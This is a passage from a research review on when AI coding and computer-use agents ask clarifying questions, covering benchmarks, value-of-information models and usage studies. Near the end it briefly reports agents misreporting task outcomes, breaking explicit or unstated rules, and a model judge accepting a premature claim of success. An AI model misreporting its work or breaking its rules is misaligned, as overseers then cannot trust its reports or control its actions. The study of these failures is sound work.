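With the mild instructions, four of the six models asked no questions about most of the vague summaries. Only Claude Sonnet 4 responded well to the stronger wording, asking more often when it needed to and slightly less often when it did not. Llama 3.1 asked more, but it asked just as often when it already had the full report, so its questions were not a sign that it had noticed missing information.

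A high ask rate is therefore evidence of good judgement only if the agent also asks less when the request is complete. Vijayvargiya and colleagues may have missed some questions, because they looked only at each agent's first three turns. An agent that read the code for longer before asking would count as not having asked.

When the researchers made questions compulsory, every model solved more of the vague tasks, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports. Even Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked when it had a choice, improved once the instructions required it to ask questions and wait for the answers. The models could ask useful questions, but they mostly did not when asking was optional.

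The models also differed in what they asked. On average, Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, but they obtained similar amounts of information. Claude looked through the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. Deepseek asked immediately and wasted some of its questions on technical details the user did not know, as a librarian can when a user is asking on someone else's behalf.

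GPT-4o's summaries were vaguer than most incomplete reports on software sites, which tend to include error messages or code. But the summaries may be closer to what people type to an agent. *RealSWE* (Lee, 2026) found that 88% of real requests to coding agents gave little beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the tasks in two standard tests.

Lee also tested which missing details mattered. Agents did significantly better when the request included the behaviour the user wanted and the reason for wanting it. Instructions for reproducing the problem and details of the user's computer set-up made no measurable difference, perhaps because agents can find the fault by running the code. Taylor thought a client's motivation was probably the most important thing for a librarian to find out, and this is some of the most direct evidence that it is also useful to an AI agent. The result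 suggests that an agent limited to one question should ask what the user is trying to achieve.

Newer models than those in Ambig-SWE still miss most gaps when asking is optional. In Trinh and colleagues' coding tasks, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models from early 2026 resolved only 24% to 36% of the gaps. They completed 1% to 9% of the tasks, compared with 67% to 85% when they had all the information. The drop is steep partly because the researchers chose tasks with three to five gaps each that agents could hardly ever complete by guessing.

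Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. They rewarded it for each question that addressed a real gap, penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones, and rewarded it at the end for the share of gaps it had found. It learned to find more of the gaps with fewer wasted questions, and it completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in coding tasks, so it had not just memorised what to ask about databases. But this kind of training needs a list of everything missing from each request, which has to be written by someone who knows what the client left out.

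## When a question is worth its cost in a long task

An agent that notices a gap in a request has to decide whether filling it is worth interrupting the client. In decision theory, the expected loss that asking would avoid is called the value of information. The agent should ask when this value is greater than the loss from taking up the client's attention and waiting for the reply. In the simplest case, the value is the chance that the agent has misread the task multiplied by the loss the mistake would cause.

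*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to software assistants. LookOut, an experimental assistant for Microsoft Outlook, read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, whichever had the highest expected value. The table gives invented values for each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1.

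| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fill in the appointment | 1 | 0 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing if the probability is below 44%, ask if it is between 44% and 75%, and act if it is higher. An unwanted question is more annoying when the user is absorbed in other work. If its value drops from 0.6 to 0.3, asking is best only between 58% and 60%.

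LookOut's mistakes did little harm, because the user could close the calendar. An agent on a long task may work for hours on a wrong assumption, or do something nobody can undo.

### The same doubt in four situations

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop asks an agent for a program, and there is a 30% chance that the agent has misread the request. Answering a question would take the owner five minutes. The table gives every loss in minutes of the owner's time.

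| Situation | Expected loss avoided | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redoing the work costs 60 minutes | 18 | 5 | Ask |
| Redoing and reviewing it cost 6 minutes | 1.8 | 5 | Go ahead |
| The action cannot be undone, and a mistake is as bad as losing 600 minutes | 180 | 5 | Ask |
| Redoing the work costs 60 minutes, but the owner is away for eight hours and the delay is as bad as losing 40 minutes | 18 | 45 | Go ahead and record the assumption |

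In the first situation, asking is worthwhile if the chance of a misreading is more than one in 12. In the second, the chance would have to be more than five in six, so an agent that can redo its work quickly should rarely interrupt anyone. In the third, a 1% chance is enough to justify a question.

In the fourth, the agent can write down which reading it chose and where in the program it matters, so the owner can check that first. It can also send the question and keep working. But if the job ends with something irreversible, such as charging customers, the agent should prepare that step and wait for the owner before taking it.

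These figures assume that the answer would remove all risk of a misreading. A question that would prevent only half of the possible misreadings is worth 9 minutes in the first situation instead of 18. Some questions are worth nothing even though the answer is informative. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the client prefers would reveal something about the client but would not help with the choice, while asking when the client has to arrive could settle it.

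### Working while the question waits

An agent can reasonably ask sooner if it has other work to do while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of an agent that can search old records for a missing detail, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or continue with work that does not depend on the detail. The model assigns separate costs to notifying the person, the time the person spends answering, and delay.

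In one of their examples, the person is available half the time, and a search of the records has a 50% chance of finding the answer. The search costs a tenth as much as notifying the person. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent with one more piece of work to do should ask immediately, because the person may answer while it works. If the person turns out to be busy, the agent searches in the meantime and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. Asking immediately lowers the total cost, even though it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks fewer questions is therefore not always more efficient.

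The calculation changes again when several agents share one client. Suppose agent A has an urgent task and will probably find its answer in the records, while agent B's task is less urgent and its search will probably fail. With only these two agents, the client should answer A first. If a third agent has a question that only the client can answer, the client should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the client free for the third agent. No agent can work this out from its own task alone. Wang and colleagues designed a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In simulations, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues assumed that the agents know all the probabilities and that people's answers are always right.

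### How the value of an answer falls during a task

Waiting to ask is also risky, because the agent may build on a wrong assumption in the meantime. Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly answers lose their value. They gave agents 84 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing agent tests and didn't let them ask questions. Instead, they supplied the missing information partway through in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON."

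The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the model usually needed when it had the full request. Each model tried each version three times, and the table gives the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. "Goal" means what the agent should produce, "input" means which data it should use, and "constraint" means a rule it should follow.

| Missing information | Full request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
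|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks with software tools: goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Short tasks with software tools: input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Coding: goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Coding: input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Coding: constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

In the short tasks, learning the goal at the 10% mark was almost as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by the 30% mark. An agent that spends 30 actions on a report for calendar quarters has wasted them all if the client meant fiscal quarters. Information about the input helped less at first and lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues had predicted this pattern, because the goal affects every later step, while the input matters only to the steps that use it. An agent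 may also find the right data on its own by exploring.

The results do not support the researchers' further claim that an answer after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no answer at all, at least not as a general rule. In the short tasks, late information about the input did seem to do harm, but in the coding tasks even the latest answers were better than none. But the coding results may make late answers look too good, because some of those tasks took only one action with the full request, so all five messages arrived at the same moment.

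Each row of the table is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. Too few cases involved missing background knowledge to show how its value changed. In the third test, set in a simulated company, agents rarely succeeded even with the full request, and timing made little difference.

Even so, the results for goals are another reason to ask about a task's purpose first. They fit the results from SWE-Clar, where agents did better when they asked before they started coding.

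The models did not ask that early on their own. In a separate experiment, each model had 100 sessions across seven incomplete office tasks and could question a simulated user at any point.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

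Gulati and colleagues say GPT-5.2 asks too many questions. That seems harsh because every request left something out, though the agent could complete some tasks without the missing detail. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to show that fewer questions are better. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may time their questions differently.

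### Calculating the value of a question

An agent cannot tell from general advice about timing whether a particular question is worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a system that estimates whether each question is worth asking.

1. A language model lists several things the client might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
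2. The model drafts a response and estimates how good it would be under each interpretation. REVOIR averages these estimates, giving more weight to the likelier interpretations. This is the value of acting now.
3. The model drafts several questions. For each one, it plays the client under different interpretations, answers the question, and works out how good its response would be once it had that answer.
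4. REVOIR subtracts the cost of reading and answering the question. If the best question is still worth more than acting now, it asks. Otherwise it acts.
5. After each reply from the client, it starts again from the first step.

Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that "free" in the request for a screen showing which bikes are free means "not booked", and a 30% chance that it means "in the shop now". A screen built on the likelier reading scores 1 if that reading is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.76. If the agent asks first, the screen scores 1, minus 0.1 for the owner's time. The agent should ask, because 0.9 is higher than 0.76.

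The answer changes if the owner can easily correct the screen afterwards. Suppose a correction fully fixes the screen but lowers the value of the result by 0.2. The screen will need correcting 30% of the time, so acting first is worth 0.94 on average, which is better than asking.

REVOIR responded to this difference in tests. On ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared a version in which the first answer was final with one in which simulated users could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR cooked for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that the kitchen test's designers had trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and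 asked roughly five times as many questions.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one. For example, the answer to an analyst's question about how the shop handles bookings might not change the program by itself, but it could bring up the regular customers.

### Learning the value from results

Huang and colleagues avoid some of this guesswork by measuring how much a question helps. During training, their system runs an unfinished task several times from the same point. In some runs the agent asks a particular question, and in the others it continues as it normally would. The value of the question is the difference in average success between the two sets of runs. A small program called a controller learns to predict this difference, and after training it has the agent ask whenever the prediction is above zero.

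This comparison is fairer than crediting a question whenever the task succeeds, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. A question's value also changes as the agent improves, since a better agent may make more use of the answer or may no longer need it. When the researchers stopped updating the controller during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points. On travel planning, the full method scored 64%, compared with 50% for the best alternative. But the method needs to replay the same conversation with the same client many times, which is possible only with simulated users.

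M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, also trained an assistant on simulated users but tested it on people. They removed details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded the assistant for the share it recovered by asking questions. With as many questions as missing details, the trained assistant recovered 78% of them and the untrained one 28%. Neither recovered more than 15% without questions, so the trained assistant did better because it asked better questions.

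In the preregistered study that followed, 76 people tried to get an assistant to recreate a picture. They wrote a request and then answered questions until they chose to stop. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, finished sooner, and got pictures closer to the original. But its questions were about 21 words longer, and people wrote longer answers.

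This is some of the best evidence that training assistants on simulated users can help real users. But the participants could look at the target picture throughout, so they always knew what they wanted. They also decided when the questions should stop. When the trained assistants decided this for themselves in simulations, they usually stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the missing information.

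### When extra questions do harm

An assistant can also ask too many questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the maximum number of questions in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at intermediate limits, then levelled off or fell as the limit rose further. The fall was clearest for the airline. The researchers suggest that redundant exchanges clutter the conversation and distract the agent.

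That is plausible, and it resembles the ICAE-Bench result, where a higher question limit led to slightly worse programs. But the agent in this experiment was a small model that completed only 18% of the tasks even when it had the user's full instructions. The experiment also included only 50 airline tasks, so two or three of them could account for a difference of a few points.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, and found that asking more questions brought diminishing returns rather than harm. They measured the burden on the user by counting questions and adding a penalty for any that were hard to read or avoidable. The table compares capped and unlimited questioning in simulated customer service.

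| Limit | Reduction in cost to the user | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 80% |

Allowing unlimited questions gave the best results on average, but questions after the third brought only about half as much benefit, relative to their burden on the user, as questions overall. Whether they were worth asking depends on how much the user minds being interrupted. A client might gladly answer five questions when booking a holiday but resent a second one when changing a seat.

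The best limit on questions also depends on the model. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked an average of 1.6 questions and gained 32 percentage points over not asking. The much older GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 and gained less than 6 points. A strict limit might suit GPT-4.1, but it would block useful questions from a model that usually asks good ones.

### Estimating the chance of being wrong

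All these calculations depend on the agent's estimate of the chance that it has misread the request, and it may be bad at estimating this. Suppose the true chance is 30% and a mistake would waste 60 minutes, as in the first situation above. An agent that puts the chance at 2% will calculate that asking saves just over a minute on average, and will go ahead without asking. Its arithmetic is correct, but it is overconfident, like an analyst who settles on the wrong meaning of "free" and feels no doubt.

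REVOIR has this weakness because the same language model lists the interpretations, plays the client and judges the responses. If the model leaves out the two bikes kept back for regular customers, no simulated owner will mention them, and a question that would have revealed them will seem worthless. Comparing candidate programs fails in the same way when all the programs are based on the same assumption. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR still worked fairly well when its picture of the user was inaccurate, but they have not yet tested it with real users.

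Extra reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. When the same researchers had GPT-5.4 mini reason for longer without REVOIR, it asked fewer questions, and its answers did not consistently improve. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose its answer instead of considering whether it had understood the question.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that let an agent ask a question only if the model's estimate of the question's value exceeded its cost. The rule did not reduce the cost to users, and it slightly lowered success. Under the same limit on questions, agents chose less valuable questions with the rule than without it. This shows that having a model estimate the value of its questions can make its choices worse, though it does not refute REVOIR, which calculates value differently.

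Records of what clients did next could improve the estimates. LookOut learned its probabilities from about 1,000 email messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and kept learning from whether users went on to schedule something. A developer could also check how often clients had corrected an agent's work on similar jobs when the agent was 95% sure it understood the request. But the records would leave out any mistake the client did not notice, so the agent would still look more reliable than it was.

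A developer can also rely more on the size of the possible loss, which is often easier to judge than the chance of a misreading. If charging the wrong customers would be as bad as losing 600 minutes, a five-minute question is worth asking whether the chance of a misreading is 2% or 30%. If the loss would be only 60 minutes, the question is worth asking at 30% but not at 2%.

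## How often agents ask in practice, and who answers

Recent tests with simulated users suggest that agents often don't consider asking a question, even when a detail is plainly missing. In records of real use, agents ask more on harder tasks, but most of the recorded sessions had a person there to answer.

### Agents that may ask but need not

*PersonaCUABench* gave nine models 74 tasks in a web browser. In 38, the agent had to find information on live websites, and in the other 36, act on a copy of a site, for example by sending an email. A simulated user worded each request as four different people might, including an expert and an older adult. In a fifth version, the agent received the complete original instruction. The agent could ask up to five questions per task. The table shows the ask rate.

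| Model | Information: user's words | Information: full instruction | Action: user's words | Action: full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 21.1% | 53.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 49.3% | 27.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 5.3% | 40.3% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 2.6% | 22.9% | 8.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 5.3% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 0% | 27.1% | 13.9% |
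| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 2.6% | 31.2% | 16.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 6.4% | 0% |

On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked almost as often when given the full instruction as when given a user's looser version, so its questions were weak evidence that it had noticed missing information. The models distinguished better between the two versions on action tasks, but partly because some users had said they wanted to review the work first. Agents asked in 78% of the cases where users had said this, mostly to confirm something, and in 16% of the cases where the user told them to act.

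Only 24% of the 609 questions the agents asked were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. The 53% were not all wasted, since confirming a stated requirement can be sensible before sending an email.

The researchers then made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting. Its average score on the requests in users' own words was 43.4% without this rule and 42.1% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On action tasks with the full instruction, its score fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. It completed one task that it had failed without the rule, but failed five that it had completed. In those five, the simulated user had answered with a new condition, such as a year for which the site had no data.

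This result reflects the simulated user's behavior as much as the effect of asking. Across the main test, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Li and colleagues had a second model review their simulated client's replies to catch such mistakes. Questions also had limited room to help, because when a user's own wording led to a lower score than the full instruction, the agent had usually acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. Only 17% of these cases lost points solely over requirements the user had never mentioned.

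### Questions that only the user can answer

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell which details to work out for themselves and which to ask about. Seven agents operated a simulated iPhone whose owner had a history of 3,051 activities. If the owner says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the history shows which restaurant but not how many people are coming this time.

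The 130 tasks averaged 0.89 details each that only the owner could supply, but agents asked far too rarely, only 0.08 to 0.35 times per task. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, obtained 44% of those details. Depending on the agent, 60% to 77% of the requests for information were necessary, meaning they sought a new detail that was not in the history.

Sometimes an agent noticed that it was missing information and guessed anyway. Qwen 3.8-27B often considered asking in its reasoning and then decided against it. In other cases, the agent didn't notice there was a decision to make. One booked a round trip on the dates the app had filled in automatically. Agents asked 2.3 times as often when the owner's preferred option was unavailable, perhaps because an obstacle on the screen is easier to notice than a missing detail.

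Ning and colleagues also added a stage before the task, in which the agent looked for gaps that the history could not fill and asked about them.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | With question stage | Qwen 3.8-27B | With question stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 39% | 54% | 26% | 35% |
| Owner-only details obtained | 26% | 85% | 21% | 69% |
| Requests that were necessary | 60% | 43% | 71% | 61% |

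This result is much better than the one from the compulsory question in PersonaCUABench. The difference makes sense, because Ning and colleagues deliberately removed details that the agent needed and tried to choose values that differed from the app's defaults. Their simulated owner was also more reliable, with 96.6% of its answers accurate and limited to what was asked. Prompting an agent to ask seems to help when something important is missing and the person answering knows what it is. However, the prompted agent also asked more unnecessary questions, which a real owner might mind more than a simulated one.

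### Successful guesses

If a test scores only the result, an agent that guessed can appear to have understood the request. In *EgoUseBench*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave agents video from the user's point of view, as smart glasses might record it. The user might ask for "one like this" while several objects were in view. The agent then had to put the right product in a shopping basket or save the right video or place.

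In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one thing, and a question would have settled which one was meant. Six models each tried every one of these tasks twice, once with the video arriving as they worked and once with the whole video available beforehand. They asked in only 7 of these 336 runs, and 6 of those 7 runs succeeded.

Many runs in which the agent asked no question also succeeded. Chen and colleagues reviewed 78 successful runs by four of the models and found that in 69, the agent chose an item while at least two interpretations were still possible. GPT-6.1 Terra completed 23 of the 28 tasks when the video arrived as it worked, although it asked only once. With unambiguous written requests, it completed all 28.

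Guessing may have been a reasonable policy here. Terra's guesses were right often enough to suggest that one reading was usually more natural, and a user can easily take the wrong tortillas out of a basket. Guessing would be more worrying if the agent also paid for them. Agents asked more often in a separate set of tasks that combined ambiguous requests with other complications. Gemini 3.8 Flash obtained an answer in 26 of these 68 tasks, but asked in only 1 of the 28 simpler tasks with live video.

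### Records of real use

Simulated users cannot show how often people tire of questions or interrupt without being asked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted Claude more on harder tasks, but interruptions rose less steeply than questions. Overall, Claude asked more often than people interrupted.

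Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. In most of the remaining cases, it asked for approval or for passwords or other access. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which suggests that Claude had sometimes gone ahead when a question would have helped. Another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow or doing too much.

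Experienced users let Claude Code run without approval more often, but they also interrupted it more. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any such approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next.

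Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the start, since those who disliked the tool had probably left by then. The records don't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments. Claude itself classified the sessions, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

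*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results from an independent collection of almost 18,000 sessions, which open-source programmers had agreed to share. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's work in another 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting that something had failed.

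The two studies don't necessarily conflict. If people interrupt in only 5 to 9% of turns, an agent can ask more often than people interrupt and still ask in few turns. The programmers in SWE-chat were also early adopters working on public projects, so they may not be typical of Anthropic's customers.

Better questions would not have prevented most of these objections. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 16,118 misunderstandings and other breakdowns in 20,574 sessions, some of which came from an earlier version of SWE-chat. In 27% of the breakdowns, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those cases the developer's request had left out something important. For example, one developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages, but the agent built a page that scrolled forever.

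Multiplying the two shares gives about 12% of breakdowns that were misreadings of an incomplete request, the kind a clarifying question could most obviously have prevented. This figure is rough because the model's classification of the cause matched that of human experts only 72% of the time. The figure also excludes mistakes that developers fixed without complaining. In a larger share of breakdowns, 38%, the agent broke an explicit instruction, sometimes by continuing to ask for confirmation after the developer had told it to stop.

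Users' knowledge of the subject matters, as does their knowledge of the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude took about five actions per message from a novice at the task, compared with twelve for an expert. Claude may do more per message for experts because they leave less out. But Anthropic rated expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions, so the link between expertise and leaving less out is partly built into the measure.

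In the same sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. An unasked question probably matters most in the other 30% of decisions about what to do. Users were presumably happy to leave some of these to Claude, though, and the study does not separate them from cases where Claude guessed without asking.

### What products do about asking

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that gives a model its information and runs its tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on the same 48 tasks, with parts of the instructions vague or missing. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7%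 of runs in the other three. The harness made more difference than the model, though mainly because of NullClaw.

Many products ask for permission more systematically than they ask for clarification. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the agent needs permission to run commands, to edit files, and to read files outside the folder where it started. It also has a planning mode, in which it behaves more like a chatbot, and an automatic mode, in which it can take many steps without approval. A permission request is a closed question about the next action. A user can approve every edit and still get the wrong program if the agent never asked what the program was for.

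A plan shows how the agent has understood the whole job before it starts, so the user has more to object to. But like a draft, a plan helps only if the user reads it closely and knows what it should include.

Some harnesses give the agent a tool for asking questions. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Thea, a system for controlling robots, which has one tool for telling the user something and another for asking a question and waiting for the answer. Thea is supposed to ask only after checking what it can observe, and it saves the user's answers as standing preferences so that it doesn't ask again.

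Saved answers should reduce interruptions, but people change their minds. In iPrefBench, agents made worse choices for users whose recent behaviour differed from a long-standing habit, such as those who had switched from window seats to aisle seats. An agent with a stored answer has even less reason to ask, so it might keep booking window seats indefinitely. If the agent showed the stored preference when using it, the user could correct it.

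### When nobody answers

Most published records cover people at the keyboard. Anthropic excluded non-interactive runs from its study of expertise, though it describes them as "a substantial share of activity". There are no comparable figures on how often agents in these runs need an answer, or what they do when they don't get one.

In AM-Bench, the researchers never replied to the agents' questions, which can make asking look like a fault. NullClaw, the harness that asked most, completed 2.3 percentage points fewer tasks correctly than Codex, another harness. The researchers estimated that NullClaw would have come out 6.4 points ahead if every question had brought the agent all the missing information. That estimate is generous, because one question may not get a complete answer, and an agent that gets one may still do worse than if it had known everything from the start. Still, whether asking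 helps can depend on whether someone is there to answer, which is more likely during office hours than overnight.

Agents were especially poor at asking about restrictions they had not been told about. When Huang and colleagues removed all mention of forbidden actions from the instructions, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but kept to the unstated rules in only 4.7% of runs. Violations are probably less common in real use, because the researchers deliberately gave the agents tools that could access forbidden material. But when an agent finishes the job, a user who was not watching has little reason to check whether it broke a rule.

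Sometimes another agent answers the question. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, a second agent that works for the first. If the subagent has a question, the first agent is like a student with an imposed query and may not know the answer. A student can say so, but the simulated users in PersonaCUABench suggest that a language model may supply a plausible detail instead.

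Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens between real agents. The mistake would be hard to catch, because the subagent would have asked a good question and received a clear answer. One safeguard would be to label each answer as coming from the user, a file or the other agent's own judgement, and to pass high-stakes questions up to the user when the answer rests only on that agent's judgement.

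Language models can also be too lenient when they check another agent's work. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent speed up programs for graphics chips and used automatic tests to stop it from finishing early. The one time a language model judged whether the agent was done instead, it accepted a premature claim of success, and a person had to overrule it.

### One person and many agents

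That project also shows that a long job can need little human attention when the goal is easy to measure. People sent 162 messages while the agent used its tools about 11,500 times, roughly 71 times per message. Most of the useful messages were questions to the agent, such as whether an apparent improvement was real. The agent could check its own progress by timing the program, but the owner of a bicycle shop has no similar test for whether a booking screen suits the staff.

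Attention becomes scarce again when one person supervises several agents. If each agent asked one question an hour and each answer took five minutes, twelve agents would take up all of that person's time, even if the questions were evenly spaced. In practice, some questions would arrive together, and agents would have to wait. By the usual rule that a question should be worth the time it takes, each agent should then ask less, since its questions also delay the others. This calculation is hypothetical, and the records from Claude Code do not show how many agents each person was running.

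A busy supervisor may also start approving requests without reading them. The usage studies cannot detect this, because careful and careless approvals leave the same record. When other companies' software used Anthropic's models through its API, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic considers these figures upper limits, and a person could be involved without examining the action.

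Some evidence, though only from simulated users, suggests that reading an agent's report is not enough to tell whether the job was done. In PersonaCUABench, users thought the job was done in 56% of the action tasks that had failed. After they saw what had changed on the website, the share fell to 27%. Some of them had asked only for a draft and were right to be satisfied at first, but agents had also misreported the outcome in about a quarter of the action tasks that lost points. A supervisor with a dozen agents is more likely to read the reports than to check the websites.

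Small decisions about when to ask also matter more when an agent has many users. If a million people each spend 30 seconds a day on an unnecessary question, together they lose more than 8,000 hours a day. But if the developer removes the question, the agent might accept the dates a travel app has already filled in, and make the same mistake for everyone travelling on other dates. No published study has measured either effect across a whole product.

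Developers can change an agent's default for everybody at once, while a library manager has to retrain staff one by one. Before changing it, developers can show a question to some users and not to others, and compare how often each group has to correct the result. This comparison would miss mistakes that nobody notices.
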